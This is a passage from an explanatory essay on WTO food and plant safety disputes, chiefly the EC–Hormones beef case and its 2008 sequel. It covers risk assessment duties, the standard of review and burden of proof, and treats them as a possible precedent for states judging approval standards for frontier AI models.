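# WTO food and plant safety disputes as a precedent for judging risk standards between states, including standards for approving AI

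## How the World Trade Organization judges health and safety rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on trade between states. Its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, covers the rules governments use to protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and diseases. ("Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, "phytosanitary" to plant health.) The agreement has been in force since 1 January 1995, and a member government that believes another has broken it can bring a case to a WTO tribunal.

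The treaty addresses disputes that ordinary trade rules handle badly, in which two governments read the same studies of a product and one allows it onto the market while the other refuses it. The exporting government suspects that the refusal protects the importer's own producers. The importing government suspects that the exporter's regulator has been lenient with a profitable industry. The studies alone cannot settle the dispute, because they estimate a risk, and how much risk to tolerate is a political choice. Gretchen Stanton, who chaired the working group that negotiated the treaty, observed in *Understanding the GATT agreement on the application of sanitary and phytosanitary measures* that an unjustified health rule is an especially hard trade barrier to challenge because it is technically complex.

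The same quarrel would arise if states had to approve frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before a company could train, release or import them. Much of the evidence would be test results, often from the developer itself, about harms that may not have happened yet. A government with a leading developer on its territory would have commercial and strategic reasons to accept those results, while other governments would have reasons to find fault with them. People look to the WTO for a model because its tribunals have spent three decades examining whether restrictions rest on evidence, while each government keeps the right to choose its own level of safety. The SPS Agreement concerns food, animals and plants, so the comparison is an analogy.

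### The hormone bans and the failure of the older rules

The older trade rules broke down in a dispute over beef. American ranchers have used growth hormones since the 1950s because treated cattle grow faster on less feed. In Europe, the hormones got a bad reputation in the 1970s. French veal producers illegally used a synthetic hormone called DES, veal was suspected of causing hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents, and consumer organizations called for a boycott. The WTO panel report in the later dispute, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), describes what followed.

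In July 1981 the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, prohibited most uses of hormones in farm animals but left five growth promoters to national rules until scientists had reported. In September 1982 the scientific group, under Professor G.E. Lamming, reached the interim conclusion that three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) would not harm consumers "when used under the appropriate conditions", and that data on two synthetic ones, trenbolone and zeranol, were incomplete. The European Commission therefore proposed in 1984 to allow controlled use of the three natural hormones. The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers rejected the proposal, and in December 1985 the Council issued a directive banning all five for growth promotion. The European Court of Justice annulled it on procedural grounds, and the Council adopted it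 again in March 1988.

The ban went further than the Communities' own scientists had advised, but a committee of the European Parliament gave reasons for it in a 1989 report. The committee said the scientists' reassurance depended on strict conditions of use, which it thought farmers would not meet. It feared wrong doses and unsupervised injections. It also wanted to restore confidence in the meat trade, and it held that a growth promoter should have to be shown to be socially and economically valuable as well as safe. Commercial interests also favored the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, a background study for the US Congress, Europe had costly beef surpluses and many of its cattle producers feared cheaper American meat. Many Americans saw the ban as disguised protectionism. Because both public fear and producers' interests supported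 the ban, an inquiry into its "real" motive would probably have been inconclusive.

The rules then in force came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dated from 1948. They mainly prohibited discrimination, so a government could not favour one foreign supplier over another, or domestic goods over imports. Article XX(b) made an exception for measures necessary to protect health. *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Prévost, 2003), a training text for the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, points out that a rule can treat domestic and foreign goods identically and still keep foreign goods out. The hormone ban, for example, applied to European farmers as well as American ones, so it was hard to challenge as discrimination.

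A newer agreement on technical barriers to trade, the Standards Code of 1979, looked more promising, though it bound only the governments that had joined it. In March 1987 the United States complained about the ban under the Code and asked for a group of technical experts to examine the science. The Communities replied that hormones were a method of production, and that the Code only prohibited governments from using such methods to get round its rules. No expert group met, because the Communities preferred a panel on the legal point, which did not settle the dispute either. On 1 January 1989, as the ban took full effect on imports, the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on European goods whose trade had been worth $93 million a year. The Communities asked for a panel on those duties, and the United States refused. Each side had now blocked the other's request, and some of the duties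 stayed in place until 1996. According to the WTO Secretariat's guide to the SPS Agreement, reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues' *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (2025), there was only one panel on food safety or animal and plant health in the 47 years of GATT dispute settlement.

### The Uruguay Round bargain

Meanwhile, the Uruguay Round of trade talks had opened in September 1986 with a mandate that included health restrictions on farm trade. Negotiators were also trying to cut agricultural tariffs and subsidies, and, according to Prévost, they did not want governments to undo those gains through health regulations.

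Griffin, in *History of the Development of the SPS Agreement*, a training module of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), records early proposals to base all standards on scientific evidence and to make importing countries justify their restrictions. Developing countries wanted common international standards so that rich importers could not set arbitrarily strict ones. By November 1990 a working group had a draft, but it had not agreed whether a state could be stricter than the international standard, or whether risk assessments should include economic considerations and consumer concerns. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, issued a compromise text that allowed stricter national rules and kept economic considerations out of risk assessment for food safety. Excluding them went against the view in the European Parliament that a growth promoter should pass a social and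 economic test. The negotiators finished in December 1993, and ministers signed the agreement in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994.

The treaty lets importing states decide how much protection they want, but exporting states can demand evidence for the restrictions meant to provide it. Annex A defines the appropriate level of protection as the level "deemed appropriate by the Member" that takes the measure. Under Article 2, members may apply a measure only as far as health protection requires, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence. They also may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail.

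Article 5 turns those conditions into specific duties:

- A member must base its measure on an assessment of the risks (Article 5.1).
- It must avoid arbitrary differences between the levels of protection it seeks in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade (Article 5.5).
- It must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. A complainant has to point to another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same level and is significantly less restrictive (Article 5.6).
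- Where the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally, but it must look for better information and review the measure within a reasonable time (Article 5.7).

Article 4 requires an importing state to accept an exporter's safety rules, even if they differ from its own, when the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. Article 7 and Annex B require members to publish their rules, give advance notice of significant new rules that depart from international standards, and maintain an office that answers other members' questions. Article 8 and Annex C require members to carry out approval procedures without undue delay. A committee of all members, which decides by consensus, discusses complaints before they turn into litigation.

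### Which rules the agreement covers, and who writes the standards

Whether a rule is an SPS measure depends on its purpose. Annex A(1), in the text that Weiler and colleagues print, lists four. A measure qualifies if a member applies it to protect

- animals or plants from pests and diseases;
- people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed;
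- people from diseases that animals, plants or their products carry, or from pests;
- its territory from other damage that pests cause.

A qualifying measure can take almost any form, including laws, bans, tests, quarantine, inspection and approval procedures. A footnote defines contaminants to include residues of veterinary drugs, so rules on hormones in meat fall within the second purpose. The measure must also protect health within the member's own territory, so a rule meant to protect consumers abroad does not qualify.

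Many safety rules fall outside this definition. Prévost gives the example of a ban on products containing asbestos, which protects health, but not against risks from food, pests or disease. Such rules usually fall under the WTO's less strict Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the successor to the Standards Code. A rule cannot be subject to both agreements.

The SPS Agreement relies on standards from three outside bodies. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by the FAO and the World Health Organization, covers food safety. The International Office of Epizootics, now called the World Organisation for Animal Health, covers animal diseases. The International Plant Protection Convention, whose secretariat is at the FAO, covers plant health. The SPS committee can identify other bodies for matters these three do not cover, but only bodies open to all WTO members.

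Codex divides the work of setting standards between scientists and governments. For veterinary drugs, a committee of independent scientists evaluates the evidence and recommends limits, such as an acceptable daily intake. Government representatives in Codex then decide whether to adopt them. Codex treats its standards as advice, but the SPS Agreement gives them more weight. Under Article 3.2, a national measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed lawful. A state may adopt a stricter measure, but it has to be ready to defend it with science. By the time the hormone dispute reached the WTO, Codex had standards for five of the six hormones at issue, but none for melengestrol acetate.

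### The stages of a dispute

The procedure comes from a separate treaty, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994). Only governments can use it, so a company has to persuade its government to bring a case. The American complaint in *EC–Hormones* illustrates the stages.

The complaining government first asks the other for consultations, which are confidential. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government may request a panel. The United States asked for consultations on 26 January 1996. Together with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, it met the European Communities on 27 March, and it requested a panel on 25 April.

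A request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. The body must establish the panel no later than its second meeting on the request, unless every member present agrees not to, so the blocking tactics used in 1987 and 1989 no longer work. A panel has three members, or five if the parties agree. They are usually trade officials, trade lawyers or academics, and nationals of the parties may serve only if both sides consent. The panel reads written submissions, holds hearings, finds the facts and applies the law to them. The hormones panel, chaired by the Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier, began work on 2 July 1996.

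**Scientific experts.** Panellists are rarely scientists, so under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement a panel "should seek advice from experts" when a dispute raises scientific or technical issues. The panel chooses the experts in consultation with the parties, and their role is only to advise it. It may also consult the relevant international organizations. In *EC–Hormones* the experts met the panel on 17 and 18 February 1997, in a session held jointly with a parallel case that Canada had brought, and their views take up some 45 pages of the report.

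**Appeal.** Either side may appeal on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the case and have 90 days to rule. They can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings but cannot reopen the evidence. The Appellate Body has been unable to decide appeals since December 2019, when it lost its quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

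A report takes legal effect when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Under GATT, any one government, including the loser, could block adoption. *A unique contribution*, the WTO's introduction to the system, explains that adoption is now automatic unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject the report.

A government that loses a dispute must bring its measure into line with the ruling. If it cannot do so immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time". In one case, an arbitrator gave the European Communities 15 months, until 13 May 1999.

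**Retaliation.** If the losing member has not complied by the end of that period, the two sides negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If they do not agree within 20 days, the complainant may ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to suspend trade concessions, which normally means raising tariffs on the other side's exports. The body must grant permission unless all members object. The Understanding calls suspension a last resort. A WTO tribunal cannot strike down a national law or order a product onto the market.

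According to the official introduction, a case should take about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. *EC–Hormones* took almost two years from the request for consultations to the Appellate Body's report, and the deadline for compliance was 16 months after that.

### The main disputes and what "precedent" means

Most of the case law relevant to judging risk standards between states comes from eight disputes. The table gives the year of the Appellate Body's report for each, except for *EC–Biotech*, where it gives the year of the panel's report because nobody appealed.

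| Dispute | Parties | Product | Year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EC–Hormones* | United States and Canada v. European Communities | Beef from hormone-treated cattle | 1998 | Did the ban rest on a risk assessment? |
| *Australia–Salmon* | Canada v. Australia | Uncooked salmon | 1998 | What must an assessment of disease risk contain? |
| *Japan–Agricultural Products II* | United States v. Japan | Apples, cherries, walnuts and other crops | 1999 | Did the evidence support separate quarantine tests for each variety? |
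| *Japan–Apples* | United States v. Japan | Apples | 2003 | Did the evidence on fire blight, a bacterial plant disease, support Japan's import conditions? |
| *EC–Biotech* | United States, Canada and Argentina v. European Communities | Genetically modified crops | 2006 | Was a halt in approvals an undue delay, and did national bans rest on risk assessments? |
| *US–Continued Suspension* | European Communities v. United States, with a parallel case against Canada | Hormone-treated beef | 2008 | Could retaliation continue after Europe had revised its ban, and how should a panel review the new science? |
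| *Australia–Apples* | New Zealand v. Australia | Apples | 2010 | Did the expert judgments in a risk assessment support the import conditions? |
| *Korea–Radionuclides* | Japan v. Korea | Fish and other food after the Fukushima nuclear accident | 2019 | Could the panel rule on whether Korea's restrictions were valid provisional measures? |

When the hormones panel ruled in 1997, the American environmental law group Earthjustice warned in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that the decision set a precedent that could bring down countless other food safety standards. Formally, the decision could not do this, because WTO reports bind only the parties to the dispute, as Duo (2025) notes in *Study on the issue of stare decisis*. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings also cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations.

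In practice later panels mostly follow earlier rulings. Ishihara (2023) observes that the Understanding does not mention precedent, yet the Appellate Body has criticized panels for departing from its findings, notably in a dispute over Mexican stainless steel. There it said that panels should answer the same legal question the same way unless there are "cogent reasons" not to. The United States objects that this turns past rulings into binding law to which it never agreed, and has given this as one of its reasons for blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. Bacchus and Lester (2020) reply that the Appellate Body does not claim that its rulings are binding, and that its reasoning only creates expectations about what the treaties mean. Bacchus is a former chairman of the Appellate Body and so hardly neutral, but the description fits the SPS cases, in which governments and panels routinely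 argue from *EC–Hormones*.

For AI, these rulings are a precedent in an even looser sense. A tribunal under a future AI treaty would have no obligation to follow them. It could use them only as a record of how judges handled a similar problem and how governments responded when they lost.

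## The duty to base a measure on a risk assessment: EC–Hormones

*EC–Hormones* was the first SPS case to go through the WTO's tribunals, and later rulings on scientific evidence build on it. Europe had decided to accept no added cancer risk from hormones in meat. The tribunals had to decide whether its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle was based on an assessment of that risk. In January 1998 the Appellate Body held that the ban was not, even though it interpreted the duty to assess risks less strictly than the panel had.

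### The treaty text

The duty comes from two provisions of the WTO's SPS Agreement. Article 2.2 requires "sufficient scientific evidence" for any measure that is not provisional, and Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment. The assessment must be "appropriate to the circumstances" and take account of the techniques that the relevant international organizations have developed. The Appellate Body reads the two provisions together, so the requirement for sufficient evidence affects what counts as basing a measure on an assessment.

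Article 5.2 requires assessors to consider the available scientific evidence, production methods, inspection and testing methods, the prevalence of particular diseases or pests, ecological conditions, and quarantine or other treatment. For risks to animals and plants only, Article 5.3 adds economic factors, such as lost production and the cost of eradicating a pest.

Annex A(4) defines risk assessment in two ways, depending on the kind of risk:

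- For pests and diseases, the assessor evaluates the "likelihood" that one will enter the importing country, establish itself or spread there, given the measures the country might apply. The assessor also evaluates the biological and economic consequences.
- For food and feed, the assessor evaluates the "potential" for harm to human or animal health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

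The definition for pests and diseases is more demanding. In *Australia–Salmon*, later in 1998, the Appellate Body read "likelihood" as probability. Sykes (2002), in *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements*, describes how it applied this reading to an Australian government report that named 24 diseases imports of uncooked salmon might spread. The Appellate Body accepted the report's account of the diseases and their consequences. But on the chances of infection it found only "general and vague statements of mere possibility", and no real comparison of how far different import rules would reduce the risk. Australia had to evaluate the probability, though it could have done so in words instead of numbers. Europe had to meet only the less demanding definition for food, which covers hormone residues in meat.

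### The ban and the complaints

The dispute concerned six hormones used to promote growth in animals. Europe had banned five of them, three natural and two synthetic, in 1988, and had banned the sixth, the synthetic melengestrol acetate (MGA), since 1981. European governments could still let vets use the natural hormones under set conditions to treat animals or manage their breeding, and traders could sell meat from those animals. A new directive replaced the older ones in July 1997 and kept the ban.

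The ban was harder on American meat packers than on European ones. The Americans could export to Europe only if ranchers kept part of their herds free of hormones and could prove it. Sykes reports that American exports at first fell from about $100 million a year to zero.

The same three panellists heard the American and Canadian complaints. In August 1997 they found that the ban violated Article 5.1. Europe appealed, arguing among other things that Article 5.1 did not apply to a state that had chosen a stricter level of protection than Codex. The Appellate Body rejected this because it saw the duty to assess risks as a counterweight to the right to choose a level of protection.

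### How the Appellate Body read the duty

The panel had described risk assessment as a two-step process in which the assessor first identifies any harmful effects of the hormones in meat and then evaluates the "potential or probability" that these effects will occur. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the two steps but objected to the word "probability", which does not appear in the definition of risk assessment for food. "Potential" ordinarily means possibility, while "probability" suggests that a risk has to reach some degree of likelihood before it counts.

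The Appellate Body also found no basis in the treaty for a minimum size of risk, which parts of the panel's report had seemed to require. A panel may only ask whether the assessment gives the measure enough support, so a government can act against a very small risk as long as someone has assessed it. However, scientists can never be certain that a substance will not cause harm, and a government could justify a ban on anything if this theoretical uncertainty counted as a risk. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that it is not the kind of risk that Article 5.1 covers.

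The panel and the Appellate Body also disagreed about what an assessor may consider. The panel had separated risk assessment, which it considered scientific, from "risk management", by which it meant the value judgments of political bodies. The Appellate Body pointed out that the term "risk management" appears nowhere in the agreement, though regulators often make this distinction. It agreed that an assessment must be systematic and objective, but held that assessors may consider factors a laboratory cannot measure, since Article 5.2 mentions production and inspection methods and its list is open-ended. It said assessors should consider the potential for harm "in the real world where people live and work and die".

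The drafting history does not settle how far this duty extends. Sandford (1999), in *Hormonal Imbalance?*, recounts that the negotiators deleted a disputed phrase about "genuine consumer concerns" but added nothing to exclude such concerns. The Appellate Body has kept to actual hazards, and Prévost (2023), in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement*, notes that it has not recognized public fears that lack scientific support.

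The panel had also imposed a procedural test, requiring proof that the European institutions had actually taken the scientific studies into account, either when they adopted the ban or later. It observed that the preambles of the directives did not mention any studies. The Appellate Body called this test an error of law. In its view, "based on" refers to an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which a tribunal can examine regardless of what the legislators had in mind. A state can therefore rely on an assessment by another member or an international organization instead of carrying out its own, which probably helps countries with few toxicologists. The drawback is that a government can adopt a restriction first and look for the science afterwards. Sandford regrets that the Appellate Body retreated from the panel's emphasis on transparency.

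The Appellate Body next considered how closely a measure has to follow the assessment. The panel had asked whether the scientific conclusions implicit in the ban matched those of the studies. The Appellate Body thought this comparison useful but too narrow to decide the case. It held that Article 5.1 requires a "rational relationship" between the measure and the assessment, meaning that the assessment's results must "reasonably support" the measure. A tribunal has to judge this case by case.

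Under this looser test, a risk assessment may set out both the mainstream scientific view and the views of scientists who disagree with it. The Appellate Body observed that governments usually follow the mainstream view, but that a responsible government may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". Relying on such an opinion does not in itself mean that the measure is unrelated to the assessment, especially if the danger is life-threatening and appears imminent.

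With these holdings, Europe had won most of the legal argument. Sandford thought they moved the balance too far towards governments that restrict trade, and would have preferred the panel's approach because it allowed only scientifically robust measures.

### Why Europe still lost

Europe's difficulty was its evidence. It relied on the 1982 Lamming report, a 1983 symposium of the International Office of Epizootics, 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the 1988 and 1989 reports of the expert committee that advises Codex, and a scientific conference it held in 1995. It also relied on several journal articles and the opinions of seven scientists from its own delegation.

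The panel accepted that some of these documents were risk assessments, in particular the Lamming report and the Codex committee's reports. But it found that the studies specifically on growth promotion had concluded that the hormones were safe, mostly on the assumption that farmers followed good practice. The Appellate Body agreed that such studies could not rationally support a ban. It corrected the panel on the burden of proof, which fell first on the United States and Canada, but found that they had met it.

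The IARC monographs and the individual scientists' work showed that the hormones, or the categories of hormone to which they belonged, could cause cancer. However, they had not examined the residues left in meat from cattle treated for growth, and a substance that causes cancer can still pose little or no danger in the amounts people eat. The definition in Annex A(4) concerns harm from substances present in food. The panel's scientific advisers also said that the Codex committee had already taken the IARC data into account. The Appellate Body therefore found the cancer studies relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". According to the WTO report, Europe had complained that the panel invented the distinction between general and specific studies in order to dismiss the monographs. That complaint seems unfair, given the wording of Annex A(4).

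### The hormone without data

There was hardly any evidence on MGA, and none of Europe's documents dealt with it directly. Europe argued that MGA imitates progesterone and that the IARC monographs covered progestins, the group to which progesterone belongs. But it had no study of how closely MGA resembles other progestins, or of how MGA residues affect people who eat them. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that there was no risk assessment for MGA.

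The complainants, the United States and Canada, told the panel that they had assessed MGA and approved it as a growth promoter, but they refused to submit the studies, which they said were proprietary and confidential. According to the WTO report, Europe argued on appeal that the panel had erred in law by condoning this refusal, but the argument did not help its case. In *Risk Regulation, Endogenous Public Concerns, and the Hormones Dispute*, Chang (2004) asks how European consumers were supposed to know that the meat was safe if nobody had assessed these risks for them.

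The result follows from the treaty, since Europe had banned a substance it had not assessed and could have commissioned its own tests. It is still uncomfortable, because a state can normally rely on another member's assessment, but here the other members kept theirs secret and won. Under the reasoning in *EC–Hormones*, a government importing an AI model would likewise have to produce an assessment even if the developer kept its safety tests confidential.

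### The risk of misuse

The studies that found the hormones safe assumed good veterinary practice, which means using the hormones as officially approved, including the waiting period before slaughter. Europe argued that ranchers might not follow these rules and that inspectors might not catch them.

The panel had refused to consider this as part of a risk assessment. It thought problems of control came from economic and social conditions, such as the profit in cheating, and could arise with any substance. It also saw no convincing evidence that hormones were harder to police than other veterinary drugs, or that a total ban was easier to enforce than regulated use.

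The Appellate Body called the exclusion a fundamental legal error. Article 5.2 mentions inspection, sampling and testing methods, which is hard to explain if assessors must assume that everyone obeys the rules. If the hormones are safe under good practice, they "may or may not be" safe without it. Both complainants accepted this inference at the hearing. Assessors may study misuse where the problem arises, whatever the origin of the risk, but they do not have to study it in every case.

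Europe won this point but lost on the facts because it had not carried out such an assessment. The Appellate Body identified two possible scientific examinations of misuse. The first was the European Parliament's inquiry, whose 1989 report had defended the ban partly by citing misuse, but the panel never received the inquiry's original studies and evidence. The second was a workshop on detection and control at the 1995 conference. Only one paper from the workshop systematically discussed the combination of misuse and weak controls, and it offered a theoretical framework without investigating what happened on farms in the United States and Canada or at Europe's borders. The Appellate Body said that the paper might be "the beginning of an assessment".

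Because of this gap, Europe probably lost its best argument. Chang points out that the ban arose partly from anxiety over scandals involving black-market and smuggled veterinary drugs. So Europe had acted partly on a concern that the law allowed, but had not backed it with evidence. The Appellate Body concluded that nothing in the record reasonably supported the ban, because there was no assessment of misuse and most, if not all, of the studies on proper use had found the hormones safe.

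### Dr Lucier's estimate

At the panel's meeting with its scientific advisers, Dr Lucier estimated the breast cancer risk from growth-promoting oestrogens for women in the United States, Canada and Europe. (Sykes describes Lucier as Europe's witness, but the WTO report includes Lucier among the panel's own experts.) Out of every million women alive, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of these cases would be related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat, plants and fungi. One case would come from eating meat that contained oestrogens as a growth promoter, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

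The panel dismissed the estimate as a statistical range from zero to one in a million and "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body took it more seriously. It noted in a footnote that the European Union had 371 million inhabitants in 1995, so up to 371 people could get cancer if the estimate was realistic.

The multiplication is rough. Lucier's rate was for women, but the footnote applied it to the whole population. Counting only women would give about 190 cases. The rate also covered cancers over the lifetimes of women alive at the time, so the cases would be spread over several decades, at perhaps two or three a year. On the other hand, the estimate left out other cancers and any misuse of the hormones. But even the lower figure shows why requiring a minimum size of risk would be hard to defend. A risk that is very small for any one person can still mean a couple of hundred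 cancers across a continent, and a government might reasonably decide that cheaper beef does not justify them.

The Appellate Body rejected the estimate because Lucier did not claim to have carried out or supervised studies of residues in meat from cattle fattened with hormones. A "single divergent opinion" of this kind was not enough to overturn studies that had looked at those residues and reached the opposite conclusion. This is more consistent with the Appellate Body's passage on minority science than it may seem, because that passage referred to "qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue at hand", and Lucier, though qualified, had not investigated the issue.

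Sykes suggests that the Appellate Body could have rejected the estimate on a simpler ground. Europe had adopted its ban years before Lucier spoke, so the ban could not have been "based on" what he said. Europe would then have been free to adopt the same ban again and cite Lucier. But the Appellate Body had ruled out this argument from timing when it rejected the panel's procedural test. If "based on" means an objective relationship, it should not matter much that the opinion came later.

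### Can a state still choose its level of protection?

Sykes, who taught law at the University of Chicago, uses the case to argue that the SPS Agreement cannot both let each state decide which risks to tolerate and require scientific evidence for restrictions. Where the science is seriously uncertain, a tribunal can accept the government's judgment of the evidence, which makes the requirement mean very little, or insist on specific proof, which prevents a state from protecting itself against risks that are real but impossible to demonstrate. Sykes thinks a tribunal can avoid this choice only where further research would settle the matter quickly and cheaply.

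Sykes considers what studies of the hormones Europe could have carried out and finds a weakness in each. It could have compared cancer rates in countries that allow growth hormones with rates in countries that ban them, but people take in oestrogens from many other sources, and cancer has many other causes. It could have tested small doses on rats, but the results might not hold for humans. It could have surveyed ranchers about misuse, but those who broke the rules would presumably have denied it. It could have tested meat at the border, but finding excess residues would not have shown how much harm they do.

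A rough calculation supports Sykes on the first kind of study. Suppose researchers compare two groups of women, only one of which eats treated beef, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of women needed in each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the ordinary rate of breast cancer and d is the increase. With Lucier's figures, p is 0.11 and d is 0.000001, so each group would need about 1.5 trillion women. That is more than ten times the number of people who have ever lived.

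Sykes is just as worried about the alternative. If the Appellate Body had accepted opinions like Lucier's, any government could have found a consultant to argue that a substance that is dangerous in large amounts must be slightly dangerous in small ones. American lawsuits over silicone breast implants and radiation from mobile phones suggest that such experts are easy to find. Protectionist governments could then meet the requirement as easily as honest ones, though Sykes believes that Europe's ban grew out of sincere fears. Sykes argues that either free trade or national choice has to give way, without saying which should.

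The usual reply is that the duty constrains a government's reasoning but not its chosen level of protection. Victor, in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, finds some support for this in Article 5, which has detailed rules on measures but almost none on the level of protection, apart from the rule on consistency. Victor concludes that the agreement mainly harmonizes how governments make their rules, and that more risk assessment may even make those rules more varied. Howse (2000), in *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade*, argues that the WTO's rules may strengthen democratic control over risk, provided that tribunals respect choices that people make knowing the facts. Prévost notes that in later cases the Appellate Body has told panels to examine whether the assessor's reasoning is "objective and coherent", and not to assess the risk themselves.

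For misuse, the reply is convincing. Europe needed some account of how often farmers gave the wrong doses, how well inspectors detected this and how it might affect the meat. Some of this evidence apparently existed in the files of a parliamentary inquiry. Sykes is right that it would not have measured the harm to health, but an assessment can be qualitative rather than a count of cancers, and for food it only has to evaluate the possibility of harm. Europe could have done this work while keeping its policy of zero added risk.

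The reply is weaker when the hormones are used properly. Europe's reasoning was coherent enough: the hormones can cause cancer, residues remain in the meat, and Europe accepts no added risk of cancer, so it bans the meat. The Appellate Body found too little evidence for the step from hormones in general to residues in meat, rather than a flaw in the logic, so it was judging the science as well as the reasoning. Victor concedes that levels of protection and measures are "two sides of the same coin". The Appellate Body also did not require Europe's officials to have reasoned from a risk assessment, since it had rejected the panel's test of whether they took one into account.

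Whether Europe could really choose zero risk therefore depends on what counts as a specific study. If Europe needed experiments that detected an effect from residues, Sykes is right that the choice was an illusion. If it needed only a careful written analysis, working from the known potency of the hormones to the amounts in meat, it could have asked Lucier to write one. Most of the 1998 ruling suggests that a written analysis would have been enough, because the Appellate Body accepted possibilities, very small risks and methods other than laboratory work. But it also complained that Lucier had not conducted or supervised studies of residues, which suggests that Europe needed experiments. The difference would be decisive for frontier AI, because assessors would have to extrapolate from test results.

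The second reading only partly solves the problem of the hired expert. The expert would have to be a respected scientist, investigate the particular risk and answer any studies that reached the opposite conclusion. A protectionist government might still find someone, though probably not for every product it wanted to keep out.

Chang defends the ruling without denying that it limits what governments can do. Public fear is a real harm even if experts consider it groundless, and a regulation that relieves it may be worth having. But producers can stir up fears about foreign goods and then lobby for protection from those goods. Chang considers the requirement for a risk assessment a reasonable safeguard against this. Prévost is less comfortable with this limit on governments, because they often respond to sincere public fears that have no scientific basis, and under the case law those fears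 count only after science has established a risk.

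## How closely judges examine the science

WTO panellists are rarely scientists, yet they must decide whether a government's scientists did their work well enough. The standard of review determines how far a tribunal may question that work. In *EC–Hormones* the Appellate Body described this standard only in general terms. It set out a detailed test in 2008, in a second dispute over the same hormones, and a 2010 dispute over New Zealand apples showed how demanding that test can be.

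### Who has to prove what

The WTO's rule on the burden of proof comes from a 1997 Appellate Body ruling on wool shirts and blouses. The complaining government must first make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence and argument that the panel would have to rule in its favour if the other side gave no effective answer. The defending government then has to rebut that case or lose.

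A complainant in an SPS dispute can succeed by showing that the importing state has no risk assessment, as the United States and Canada did for the hormone MGA, or that the existing assessment does not support the measure. It does not have to prove that its product is safe. The exporter formally bears the initial burden of proof, but the importer does much of the practical work because it has a duty to assess the risks.

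The complainant still has to argue its own case, because a panel may use experts to understand the evidence but not to make a claim that the complainant left out. In *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, the panel's experts suggested a less restrictive way to check whether fumigation worked on different varieties of fruit, and the panel ruled against Japan partly on that basis. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the United States had never argued for the alternative.

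The parties' roles in *US–Continued Suspension* were unusual because Europe was the complainant, but the panel had to examine Europe's own ban. After losing in 1998, Europe commissioned 17 studies, which its scientific committee on veterinary matters reviewed in three opinions between 1999 and 2002. A 2003 directive then banned the hormone oestradiol-17β for growth promotion outright and the other five hormones provisionally. The United States and Canada thought the new ban was no more lawful than the old one and kept their retaliatory duties, so Europe brought a case against them.

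*United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC–Hormones Dispute* (2008), a report by the WTO's Appellate Body, criticizes how the panel handled the burden of proof. The panel first presumed that Europe had complied in good faith, then said that the United States and Canada had refuted this, and then that the presumptions on each side had "neutralized" each other. The Appellate Body objected that a government can act in good faith and still fail to comply. It also found that the panel had declared Europe's case refuted before analysing the directive, and had left it unclear who had to prove what. According to the report, a government in Europe's position should describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrects the earlier violations, and its opponents must then rebut that explanation.

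### Between a fresh review and total deference

In 1998 Europe asked for a lenient standard, under which a panel would accept any reasonable judgment by a national authority on complex scientific facts. At the other extreme, a panel could review the evidence afresh, or *de novo*, and replace the authority's conclusion with its own.

The Appellate Body rejected both approaches. It thought panels were poorly suited to redoing the scientific work, but it also said that total deference could not produce the "objective assessment of the facts" that Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires. The standard of review had to reflect the balance in the SPS Agreement between the powers members had given to the WTO and those they had kept.

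This formula excludes the extremes but gives little guidance on the wide range between them. The Appellate Body's own handling of the evidence did not make the standard much clearer. Its rejection of Dr Lucier's cancer estimate came close to weighing the science.

### The test of 2008

The central scientific question in the second hormone case was whether oestradiol-17β is genotoxic, meaning that it damages genetic material. If a substance causes cancer only through its hormonal activity, a small enough dose may have no effect, and regulators can set a threshold below which residues are safe. Europe's scientists concluded that oestradiol was genotoxic and that they could not establish a threshold, so any extra exposure from meat was a potential risk, especially to children before puberty. Other scientists replied that nobody had good evidence of such damage in living animals, as opposed to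 cells in a laboratory.

The panel consulted six scientists individually and summarized their answers at length. On some points it followed the majority, and on others it adopted the opinion it found most specific and best argued. It concluded that the evidence did not support the European position.

The Appellate Body held that the panel had carried out the wrong exercise. Assessing the risk is the importing state's task, and the panel's task is only to review the assessment. The review has four steps:

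1. The panel identifies the scientific basis on which the state adopted the measure.
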